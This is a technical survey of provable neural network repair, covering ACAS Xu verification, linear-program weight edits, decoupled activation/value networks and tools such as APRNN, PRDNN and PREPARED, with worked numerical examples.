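# Patch networks, decoupled layers and direct weight edits in neural network repair

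## What a repair has to do, and why changing one weight is hard to control

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it gives acceptable outputs on inputs where it used to fail, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Repair usually follows testing or formal verification. Testing finds individual inputs with wrong outputs. Verification tries to prove that a whole range of inputs contains no such failure, and when the proof fails it can return a counterexample, an input that breaks the required property. A trained network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers (its weights and biases, together called its parameters) that training has adjusted to fit examples, so an engineer can't look for a faulty line as in an ordinary program.

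A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 small networks, under 3 MB in all, that can replace the table. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which the intruder lies, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for every combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network N2,9 covers the case where the previous advisory was "weak left" and 100 seconds remain. *Provable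 Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives its size as 13,350 parameters, though a network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs has 13,305.

Property φ8, one of those that Katz and colleagues checked, covers an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with both aircraft at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. In this situation, N2,9 should either declare the aircraft clear of conflict or continue advising "weak left". After about eleven hours of computation, the verifier found an input on which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to remove it by retraining. Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that still includes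 ACAS Xu, with 186 pairs of network and property and about two minutes allowed for each. The organizers confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. Confirming a repair is harder, because the repaired network has to be right on every input that the property covers.

### The repair specification

A repair specification is a set of inputs together with a linear constraint that the repaired network's output must meet on each of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur write the constraint as A·N′(x) ≤ b, where N′ is the repaired network and the matrix A and vector b may differ from input to input. For example, the constraint can require output 3 to be at least as large as output 1, and a few such inequalities together determine which class an image classifier must choose. The set of inputs is finite in point repair, while in region repair it includes whole regions, each with infinitely many inputs.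 One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's region specifications requires the network to classify a handwritten digit correctly at every point on the straight line from a clean image to the same image covered in fog.

A repair needs a source of correct outputs. For ACAS Xu, the old lookup table can serve as the formal specification, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses it as one. However, φ8 does not fit the format because it accepts either of two advisories, and no set of linear constraints that must all hold can express that "or". Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required, at each point their method checks, whichever of the two advisories N2,9 already ranked higher. They also replaced the five-dimensional input region with ten two-dimensional slices through it. The resulting specification is stricter than φ8 on the slices but sets no constraints elsewhere, so a network that meets it may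 still violate φ8 between the slices.

A specification of this kind also covers only one decision at a time. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop in time. The mistake that needs correcting happened several steps earlier, at an input that looked harmless.

### Why more training is not enough

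Retraining and fine-tuning are the obvious ways to repair a network, but neither guarantees that the constraint will hold. Retraining adds the faulty inputs, with corrected outputs, to the original data and trains again. It is slow, and the original data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and continues training on a small set of corrected examples. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reduces the average error over the training examples, but a region contains infinitely many other inputs. If training fails to satisfy the constraint, the failure doesn't show whether a repair was impossible or the learning rate was badly chosen.

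Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned N2,9 on more than 150,000 inputs sampled from their ten slices. This was meant to correct the network's errors on those inputs, but it increased them from 3 to 181. It also introduced errors on 650 of 5,466 other inputs that N2,9 had handled correctly. However, it corrected all but 216 of another 5,466 inputs that violated φ8.

Fine-tuning has worked better on other networks. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), it repaired all 18 of the small networks in the study, in every run, taking about three seconds per run. The study checked these repairs on a large number of cases, which does not prove that they hold for untested ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods and found that those which retrain or fine-tune the whole model correct the most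 errors, although no method did best at this while also preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct answers. The argument for provable repair therefore depends on its guarantee, because ordinary training is a strong competitor on average success.

One could try to get the guarantee by repairing the network, running a verifier, adding any new counterexample to the repair set, and repeating. If this loop ends, the verifier has proved that the repaired network meets its specification. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons under linear specifications. It also shows that the loop may run forever for neural networks with an unbounded set of inputs to repair.

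### Linear regions, polytopes and linear programs

Methods that guarantee a repair use the geometry of ReLU networks. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU is the activation function max(x, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive.

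Sotoudeh and Thakur's running example has one input x and one output y. For x ≥ 0 only two of its neurons matter, and

y = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is on, and y = −x. Above 1, both are on, the two x terms cancel, and y stays at −1. Each of these intervals is a linear region, a set of inputs that switch the same neurons on. Inside a linear region, the network computes a single affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

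With more inputs, the linear regions of a network on a bounded domain are polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two neurons. The first neuron is on when x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and the second when 2x₁ ≥ x₂. Those two inequalities, with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, describe the region where both are on. The region can also be described by its corners, (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). The network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 there, which gives 2, 3, 1.5 and 0 at the four corners. Suppose the specification requires outputs between 0 and 2. An affine function on a polytope takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so checking these four is enough to check every input in the region. The output of 3 at (1, 1) violates the specification.

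The shortcut fails when a region of interest crosses a border between linear regions. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) show a one-input network whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. After a repair of the two endpoints, the outputs there are 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at x = 2, where the graph bends, is 0.532. A region repair therefore has to split the region along such borders or move the borders out of it. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an estimate that the number of pieces grows like mⁿ for m neurons and an n-dimensional region. For the 300 neurons of N2,9, that is on the order of 90,000 pieces in a two-dimensional slice and over two trillion in the full five-dimensional region, which explains the use of slices.

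The choice between inequalities and corners also affects how much computation is needed. The input region of φ8 is a five-dimensional box, with 10 inequalities and 32 corners. A box around a 784-pixel image has 1,568 inequalities and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Tao and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for converting one description into the other in general.

The last tool is the linear program (LP): minimize a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Solvers can do this in polynomial time, or report that no solution exists. Take the one-input network again and ask for an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it now gives −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it now gives −1. Let only the two output weights change, from −1 and 1 to unknowns u and v. At x = 0.5 the neurons pass on 0.5 and 0, and at x = 1.5 they pass on 1.5 and 0.5, so the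 constraints are

−1 ≤ 0.5u ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ 1.5u + 0.5v ≤ 0.

The solution with the smallest total change is u = −1.6 and v = 4.4. The total is a sum of absolute values, which an LP can handle with a few extra variables. The outputs at both points are now correct, but the output at x = 2, which the specification did not cover, has risen from −1 to 1.2.

### One weight, two effects

That example was easy because the unknown weights came after the last ReLU and so could not affect which neurons were on, as earlier weights can. In the same network, changing the second neuron's input weight from 1 to 2 makes that neuron compute max(0, 2x − 1). This raises the slope in the right-hand region from 0 to 1, but it also moves the region's border, because the neuron now switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Every input between 0.5 and 1 therefore falls under a different affine function. The same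 weights set both the slopes and the positions of the borders, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling.

Coupling prevents the repair from being written as a linear program, because the output is not a linear function of the weight. For a weight w and a fixed input x = 0.75, the output is −0.75 + max(0, 0.75w − 1), which stays constant until w reaches 4/3 and then increases. Every input in the specification has its own threshold, and in a deep network a change in one early weight passes through all the later layers, where it can switch more neurons on or off. In the worst case, an exact method must search through combinations of on and off neurons. Repairing even a single layer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

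Researchers have put the change in three places. An in-place edit changes existing weights and keeps the architecture, so the repair method must account for coupling directly. A decoupled network has two copies of the weights. One copy, the activation channel, determines which neurons are on, and the other, the value channel, computes the output. The repair changes only the value channel. A patch network is an extra module whose output is added to the original network's output to correct it near the faulty inputs.

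### Measuring a repair

Efficacy is the share of the repair specification that the repaired network satisfies, and a provable repair has to reach 100%. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs unlike the repaired ones. Tao and colleagues measure it on a separate set of such inputs. For the fine-tuned N2,9, drawdown was 650 of 5,466 inputs, or about 12 percentage points. Generalization is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not in the specification. The same network gained about 96 percentage points on these.

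Drawdown is a net figure, so a repair that breaks 100 inputs in the set and fixes 100 others has a drawdown of zero. You et al. instead count regression faults, the cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. These faults matter to users who have learned where they can rely on the old network. For N2,9 the two counts are the same, because the old network got every input in the drawdown set right.

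A repair is local to the extent that it changes the network's outputs only on the inputs that needed repair. A changed output counts even if the label stays the same. Fu and Li ask for a strict version, in which the network computes exactly the same function as before on every linear region that does not touch the repaired one.

A small change in weights can cause a large change in outputs, so limiting the weight change does not guarantee a local repair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines repair with a budget of at most k altered parameters, because a patch must be small enough for the rest of the safety case to survive. But in the coupling example, changing one weight by 1 changed the output by x for every x above 1, so inputs further from the border were disturbed more. Conversely, multiplying the second neuron's incoming weight and bias by 100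 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 changes the parameters enormously but leaves every output the same. Fu and Li therefore minimize the largest difference between the old and new outputs, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur minimize the change in the weights.

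## Editing the existing weights

An in-place edit doesn't change the network's size or running time, and the edited network runs on the same software as the original. Coupling makes these edits difficult. Methods that prove their repairs correct avoid this problem by holding something fixed, usually most of the layers or the on/off states of the neurons, but this limits which repairs they can find.

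### Exchanging weights and inputs

A verifier takes a network with fixed weights and searches for an input that breaks a property. Point repair searches for new weights given fixed inputs. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) treated the weights as the unknowns in a verification problem, so that an existing verifier could search for the repair.

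Their example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

The network chooses the label with the larger output. At the input (3, 4), the hidden neurons give 0 and 2, the outputs are −2 and 2, and the network chooses label 2. Suppose that label 1 is correct. If all eight weights may change, the outputs contain products of unknowns from the two layers. Goldberger and colleagues therefore let only one layer change. With changes w₁ to w₄ in the first layer, the hidden neurons at (3, 4) become

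h₁ = max(0, 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5), h₂ = max(0, 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

These formulas describe another small ReLU network, whose inputs are the four weight changes. A verifier can check whether changes that each lie between −δ and δ can make y₁ at least as large as y₂. If so, those changes are the repair, and a binary search over δ finds the smallest repair to within a small tolerance. For several faulty inputs, the verifier checks one copy of this network per faulty input, and all copies share the same four weight changes.

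The ReLUs still make the search hard. For label 1 to score strictly highest, h₁ has to switch on and exceed h₂, which takes weight changes of just over 5/7, or about 0.71. No first-layer edit of any size can do this while keeping both neurons in their present states. A solver may therefore have to try different combinations of on and off neurons. There are four combinations here, and 2¹⁰⁰ if 100 neurons depend on the edited weights.

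No known method avoids this search in every case, because one-layer repair is NP-hard. Any verification question about a network can be turned into a repair problem by adding a layer in front of the network and feeding that layer the constant 1. The new layer's weights then act as the original network's inputs, which reverses the exchange of roles. A program that could always repair this layer within a given budget could therefore also answer the verification question, and verification is NP-complete.

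Region repair is probably harder still, since even checking a proposed repair requires a verifier. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers region repair with at most k changed weights. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem lies in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" If they can be any real numbers, it lies in a similar class defined over the reals. The paper conjectures that region repair is as hard as any problem in these two classes.

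### Why the last layer is easier

The output layer has no ReLU after it. If only this layer changes, the hidden values at (3, 4) stay at 0 and 2, and the outputs are

y₁ = 2(−1 + w₃), y₂ = 2(1 + w₄),

where w₃ and w₄ are now changes to the output weights that multiply h₂. Everything is linear, so an LP can minimize the largest change. Its solution is w₃ = 1 and w₄ = −1, which brings both outputs to 0. In practice, the specification would add a small margin so that label 1 wins instead of tying. This edit is larger than the 0.71 needed in the first layer, so the easiest layer to repair is not always the one that needs the smallest change.

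Goldberger and colleagues also used this method to test how well an owner's watermark resists removal from a network. For properties that cover a whole region, they ran point repair in a loop with a verifier, and in each round computed the smallest change to the original network that fixed every counterexample found so far. If the loop ends, no smaller change to that layer could have worked, because any network that satisfies the property throughout the region also satisfies it at those counterexamples.

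On an ACAS Xu network, the researchers stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still working on the third repaired network. The first two rounds had each changed a single weight in the last layer and the third had changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. The counterexamples lay far apart, which suggests that the fault was too widespread for a few tiny changes to fix.

### Fixing the on/off states

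Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, edits earlier layers using only linear programs. It chooses the on/off state of every affected neuron in advance and includes those states in the constraints. Fixing a neuron's state replaces max(0, z) with either z or 0, so there are no combinations of states to search.

Their example is the one-input network from the previous section, in which repairing two endpoints left an error between them. It has three hidden neurons, here called A, B and C in the order of the formula:

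y = 0.5·max(0, −x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 0.5x) − 0.5

A is on for negative x, C for positive x, and B for x above 2. The outputs at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5 are currently 0.25 and −0.25. Suppose first that both must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The repair takes five steps.

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the states. At each input, A is on and B and C are off.
2. Choose a layer and treat its weights as unknowns, together with the biases of that layer and all later layers. Later weights stay constant because they would multiply other unknowns. Biases are only added, so they can vary freely.
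3. Write the recorded states as inequalities. If a is A's input weight and b its bias, A stays on at −1.5 when −1.5a + b ≥ 0. Similar inequalities keep B and C off.
4. Write the output under those states. At −1.5 it is 0.5(−1.5a + b) + c, where c is the output bias, and it must lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
5. Solve the LP for the smallest combined change in the parameters and in the outputs at the listed inputs.

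The solver changes A's input weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. The outputs become 0.1 and −0.1. Since all three neurons have the same states at both inputs, the network is affine between them, and the repair holds on the whole interval.

The next requirement is an output between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3, which the endpoint repair failed to meet. The states at the two endpoints differ because B is off at 1.5 and on at 3. The graph bends at x = 2, where B switches on, and the output there reached 0.532 after that repair.

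APRNN first moves the bend out of the interval. It takes one reference point, here 1.5, and requires the neurons to have the same states at both endpoints as at that point, so B must also be off at 3. An LP with no constraint on the output finds the smallest change that does this. B's input weight falls from 1 to 0.75 and its bias from −2 to −2.25, which moves its switching point from 2 to 3. C's input weight also falls, to 0.333.

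The network is now affine from 1.5 to 3, so correct outputs at the endpoints guarantee correct outputs in between. A second LP enforces the limits on both intervals by changing the output weights of A and C to 0.2 and 0.6 and the output bias to −0.2. The output is now 0.1 at x = 1.5, 0.2 at x = 2 and 0.4 at x = 3. The new output bias also changes outputs outside both intervals, raising the output at x = 0 from −0.5 to −0.2.

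In a deep network, APRNN repeats the first stage on successive groups of layers until the network is affine on every region in the specification, and then adds the output requirements. Each LP solves for the weights of only one layer, but the whole procedure can change weights in many layers. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of corners. Tao and colleagues used this procedure to repair full five-dimensional regions of the ACAS Xu network N2,9.

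The method also works with some activation functions that are only partly linear, but less well. Hardswish, for example, is curved between −3 and 3, so APRNN has to push each affected neuron's sum out of that range. Repairing a small digit classifier with Hardswish on 100 images reduced its accuracy on ordinary digits by 25 percentage points. With GELU, the activation function in most transformers, the drop was 42 points.

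### Repairs that the linear program misses

If the LP has a solution, the repaired network meets the specification. But the LP can have no solution even when a repair exists, because the fixed states can rule out every repair. Tao and colleagues give an example in the same network, where the output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3, and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three points lie in the linear region above 2, so if they keep their present states, the output at 3 is the average of the outputs at 2.5 and 3.5. That average is at most 0.45, so the LP has no solution.

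A repair does exist, though. If the point 2.5 takes its states from x = 1.5, where B is off, the bend moves to somewhere between 2.5 and 3, and the three requirements no longer conflict. APRNN lets the user choose other reference points like this. A failed LP therefore shows only that no repair exists for the chosen states and layer. Trying every choice would bring back the search through combinations that the method was designed to avoid.

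### Large image classifiers

Tao and colleagues tested point repair on two classifiers, ResNet152 (60.2 million parameters) and VGG19 (143.7 million), both trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. For each network they chose 50 misclassified photographs from a set that commonly fools classifiers, and 50 others with fog added by software. They solved only for weights in a single layer near the output.

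| Network | Repaired images | Time | Drawdown (points) | Generalization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 50 difficult photographs | 2,935 s | 1.33 | not measured |
| VGG19 | 50 difficult photographs | 3,671 s | 0.72 | not measured |
| ResNet152 | 50 foggy photographs | 2,666 s | 1.32 | 19.00 |
| VGG19 | 50 foggy photographs | 1,918 s | 0.02 | 23.00 |

Every repair succeeded, taking between half an hour and just over an hour. The proof covers only the 50 listed images, which are few constraints for a network with tens of millions of parameters. The generalization figures come from the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog, so they don't show whether the repair helps with new scenes.

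Vision transformers relate patches of an image to one another through nonlinear operations that APRNN's on/off constraints cannot describe. But their last layer is linear, so the LP for output layers still applies. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024), Nawas, Tao and Thakur made this LP small enough to handle thousands of images.

The standard LP treats every weight in the last layer as unknown. In ViT-B/16, this layer turns 768 numbers into 1,000 scores, which gives 769,000 unknowns. Nawas and colleagues change only the weights for labels that occur in the repair set. For 14 labels, that leaves 10,766 unknowns. To keep the other 986 labels from outscoring the correct one, they require the correct label's new score to exceed the highest score that the original network gave any label for that image. This is sufficient because the scores of those 986 labels don't change.

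With 700 images from 14 labels, the standard linear program (LP) took 28,115 seconds and the reduced LP took 261 seconds. On larger sets, the standard LP ran out of memory, but the reduced LP repaired the network on 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds with a drawdown of 0.12 points.

The largest tests in the main comparison used 10,000 images from 20 labels. These images came from 100 photographs, five per label, which the researchers altered with four kinds of weather or lighting, five levels of severity and five rotations, so the task was less varied than the image count suggests. On a second transformer, ViT-L/32, the LP alone had a drawdown of 0.02 points and a generalization of 31.69 points. Briefly fine-tuning the last layer before applying the LP raised drawdown to 0.74 points and generalization to 37.76.

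Fine-tuning all layers of ViT-L/32 on 2,000 of these images reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 77% to under 0.2%, close to random guessing. This is a weak comparison because the training used only four labels and did nothing to preserve accuracy on the other 996 classes.

The same last-layer repair caused much more drawdown on older architectures. For 2,000 images, the LP's drawdown was 11.28 points on ResNet152 and 1.03 on VGG19, compared with 0.01 on ViT-L/32. Nawas and colleagues do not establish why. APRNN's drawdown on ResNet152 was much lower, but that repair covered only 50 images and changed an earlier layer.

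### Bounds in place of corners

APRNN's repair time depends on the number of corners of the input region, which doubles with every input that can vary independently. Tao and colleagues tried to make a small digit classifier robust to changes in a few of an image's 784 pixels. When 16 pixels could vary, the region had 65,536 corners and the repair took 13,193 seconds (more than three and a half hours).

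In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur replaced the corners with upper and lower bounds on every neuron. Verifiers also use such bounds, but for known weights. A repair has to find the weights, so its bounds have to be formulas in them.

If a pixel can take any value from 0.2 to 0.4 and its weight w is unknown, its contribution to the next neuron is at most the larger of 0.2w and 0.4w. An LP can express this with a variable v and two inequalities, v ≥ 0.2w and v ≥ 0.4w, which hold whether w is positive or negative. A lower bound needs two more inequalities. The upper bound on a ReLU's output must be at least 0 and at least the upper bound of the neuron's sum. The LP passes these bounds through the network and requires the final ones to satisfy the specification. Later weights stay constant, as in APRNN, but neurons no longer have to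 keep a fixed state throughout the region. The size of the LP grows with the number of pixels instead of the number of the region's corners.

However, separate bounds ignore the relationships between neurons' values. If two neurons both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their separate bounds allow any difference from −1 to 1. The LP may then change weights to prevent outputs that never occur, or fail to find a repair that exists.

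This looseness did little harm on the benchmarks that Tao and Thakur took from the 2022 verification competition. Their tool, PREPARED, solved all 423 problems in which a network violated one property, each within 45 seconds. They compared it with earlier methods paired with a verifier that kept supplying counterexamples. APRNN solved 117 of these problems within ten minutes each, and a training method that penalizes violations solved 185. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 problems and APRNN solved 48.

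*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds to make a classifier treat similar people alike. The method first adjusts the earlier layers so that similar inputs reach the last layer with similar values. It then computes the range of those values and solves for new last-layer weights that give an acceptable result throughout the range. The guarantee covers whole sets of similar inputs.

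### Constraints on slopes

Some requirements concern how fast the output changes. A network is globally robust if nearby inputs give nearby outputs everywhere in the input space. In *Neural network editing*, Fu (2024) proves that any violation involves a large gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to the inputs. This is because an output that changes a lot over a short distance must be steep somewhere along the way.

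In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so Fu uses the slopes to identify the regions that violate the property. Fu then solves a convex optimization problem for the smallest weight change that provably repairs them. The method also handles individual fairness. It mainly adds a way to locate the faulty regions, whereas APRNN and PREPARED start from regions the user supplies.

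Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* constrains the gradient directly at chosen inputs. Their tool, ProGrad, keeps the on/off states fixed, as APRNN does. In the one-input example, B and C are on at x = 4, so the slope there is −0.5 times B's input weight plus C's input weight, which is originally −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Requiring the slope to be at least 0.1 is a linear constraint on those two weights, so it can go directly into an LP.

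This method works on much larger models than most provable repair methods, because it can leave all but the last few layers unchanged. Tao and Thakur applied it to ResNet image classifiers and to the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In one case, a small Llama 3 model had misclassified a positive sentence as negative. They edited it so that each word's gradient-based influence on the answer was close to that word's influence in a larger model that had answered correctly. The small model then answered correctly too. The guarantee covers only the gradients at the chosen inputs, not those in the regions around them.

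### Searching without a proof

Other methods search, without a proof, for weights that perform well on examples. They can work with any activation function and with goals that are hard to write as linear constraints. In *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) look for the neurons whose values differ most between correctly and incorrectly handled inputs. They then adjust those neurons with particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly moves many candidate sets of weights towards the best ones found so far.

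Liang and colleagues estimate a repair's success over whole regions from random samples. Let q be the share of samples that were correct before the repair, v the fraction of those that the repair breaks, and u the fraction of faulty samples that it fixes. The estimated share of correct inputs afterwards is q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u. With q = 0.9, v = 0.01 and u = 0.95, this is 98.6%. That may be good enough for a photo classifier, but an estimated 1.4% of the region would still be wrong, and a single counterexample is enough to fail verification.

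*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among its contributors, to choose which neurons to edit. Its tool, SHARPEN, ranks the layers and then the neurons by how much their contributions differ between normal and faulty behaviour. It then draws random changes to the selected weights, scores them, and concentrates the next draws around the best ones. The score combines the remaining errors, the loss of accuracy, the shift in neuron values and the size of the weight change.

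Sun and colleagues also tested SHARPEN on backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as a small patch of pixels, that make a network choose the attacker's label. On a VGG13 classifier, SHARPEN reduced the success of such attacks by 98.73% on average, while accuracy fell by 0.95%. Repairs took 80 seconds on average across all the backdoor tests. However, to find the faulty neurons, the researchers compared the attacked network with a clean copy from before the attack. Someone who still has that copy could use it instead, so the results are weak evidence of how well SHARPEN would repair networks that arrive with a backdoor.

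The same researchers compared SHARPEN with APRNN on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 95% on VGG13 and 99.8% on a ResNet18 classifier, and accuracy fell by less than 1% on both. APRNN reduced accuracy by up to 33.98%. The two tools had different tasks, because APRNN has to correct every input on its list, whereas SHARPEN can leave some wrong when fixing them would lower accuracy too much elsewhere.

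## Separating the activation weights from the value weights

A decoupled network has two copies of its weights. One copy determines which neurons are on, and a repair changes only the other, so the linear program does not need the constraints that APRNN adds to keep neurons in fixed states. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced this design in 2021 with a tool called PRDNN. The design lets a linear program repair any single layer, including layers that feed into ReLUs. However, the repaired network may give clearly different outputs for two almost identical inputs.

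### Running an input through both channels

The activation channel is a copy of the original network and runs normally. The value channel receives the same input but uses its own weights to compute the output. Each value neuron adds its bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if the matching neuron in the activation channel is on, and zero otherwise.

The one-input network from the coupling example computes y = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) for x ≥ 0. Suppose the second neuron's input weight rises from 1 to 2 in the value channel only.

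- At x = 1.5, the activation sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so both neurons are on. The value sums are 1.5 and 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, and the output is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5.
- At x = 0.75, the activation sums are 0.75 and −0.25, so only the first neuron is on. The second neuron's value sum is 0.5, but it contributes nothing because the neuron is off. The output stays at −0.75.

In an ordinary network, the same edit would switch the second neuron on at x = 0.75 and change the output to −0.25. Decoupling keeps the border between the two linear regions at x = 1.

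A value neuron that is on can also pass on a negative sum, which an ordinary ReLU never does, so some repairs need smaller weight changes. In Goldberger and colleagues' example, the network assigns label 1 to the input (3, 4) once the second hidden neuron's value falls from 2 to below zero. An ordinary ReLU can't output a negative value, which is why their first-layer repair needed weight changes of just over 5/7. In a decoupled network, lowering both of the second neuron's input weights by just over 2/7 is enough, because 2 − (3 + 4) × 2/7 = 0.

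For activation functions without on and off states, such as the S-shaped tanh, the value channel replaces the curve with its linearization, the tangent line at the activation neuron's sum. If that sum is −1, tanh gives about −0.76 and has a slope of about 0.42, so a value neuron with sum s outputs −0.76 + 0.42(s + 1). When s is also −1, this equals tanh(−1). When s is −0.5, it gives −0.55, while tanh would give −0.46. ReLU follows the same rule, since its linearization is the line y = x when the activation neuron's sum is positive and y = 0 when it is negative.

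*Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) separated activation weights from value weights before PRDNN did. It proposed neurons in which one set of weights determines whether the neuron is on and another computes what it passes on. In a network with several layers of these neurons, both sets are applied to the same output from the previous layer, so an edit to an early value weight can still switch a later neuron on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur's proofs rely on keeping the activation and value channels separate all the way to the output.

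### Three properties that make repair tractable

If both channels have the same weights, the decoupled network computes exactly the same function as the original, so a repair can start from there. Matching neurons in the first layer have the same sums, and the linearization of an activation function equals the function at the point where it is taken. The two channels therefore produce the same values in the first layer, and likewise in each later layer up to the output.

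For a fixed input, the output is also an affine function (linear plus a constant) of the weights in any one value layer. Editing that layer doesn't change the activation channel or earlier value layers, so the layer's inputs stay the same and its weighted sums are linear in its weights. Every later value layer then applies a fixed affine function to what it receives.

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020), which studies how gates work in ordinary training, separately introduced the same kind of two-part network, with one part for the gates and one for the values. A follow-up, *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021), writes the output as a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input value times the weights along it if all its gates are open, and zero otherwise. A path uses at most one weight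 from each layer, so weights multiply each other only across layers, which is why PRDNN edits one layer at a time. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing several layers either by solving a harder quadratic problem or by applying the linear program to each layer in turn.

The third property is that changing the value weights does not move the linear regions of a ReLU network. The activation channel sets the borders of these regions, and the repair does not change that channel. Inside each region the same neurons stay on, so the value channel still computes a single affine function there.

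Fixed regions also rule out some repairs. Tao and colleagues give the example of the three-point specification that APRNN could meet only by moving a border between the points. In a decoupled network, no edit to the value weights can move a border.

### The linear program for points

Let Δ be the list of changes to the weights of the chosen value layer. Because the output is linear in those weights, the repaired output at an input x is exactly

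N′(x) = N(x) + JΔ,

where J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each of the layer's weights. Standard machine-learning software can compute it automatically. In an ordinary network, this formula would hold only approximately and only for small changes.

Substituting the formula into the specification A·N′(x) ≤ b gives A·JΔ ≤ b − A·N(x). Everything except Δ is known, so the constraints are linear in Δ. PRDNN collects them for all points in the repair set, and the solver finds the smallest Δ, measured by either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. If the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, no edit of that value layer can meet the specification. The method needs no step size or other training settings. For point repair, it works with tanh and similar activation functions as well as ReLU.

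Sotoudeh and Thakur's example repairs the one-input network at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 under the same limits as before, but through its hidden layer. Let a be the change to the first neuron's input weight, c the change to the second neuron's input weight, and d the change to its bias. Only the first neuron is on at 0.5, and both are on at 1.5, so the constraints are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5c + d ≤ 0.

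The requirement at 0.5 means that a must be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the requirement at 1.5 becomes 1.5c + d ≥ 1.7. A unit of c adds 1.5 to the left side and a unit of d adds only 1, so the smallest change that meets the requirement is c ≈ 1.133 and d = 0. The repaired outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

The hidden-layer repair makes a total change of about 1.73, while repairing the same two points through the output weights took changes of 0.6 and 3.4, a total of 4. But the hidden-layer repair leaves a gap in the graph at x = 1.

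### From regions to corners

To repair a region of inputs in a network with piecewise-linear activation functions, PRDNN splits the region into pieces on which the network is linear and applies the same linear program to the corners of every piece. Correcting the corners corrects the whole piece, because the repair doesn't move the borders between pieces and so the network remains linear on each one. This doesn't work with tanh, because the linearization changes from one input to the next and the region can't be split into linear pieces.

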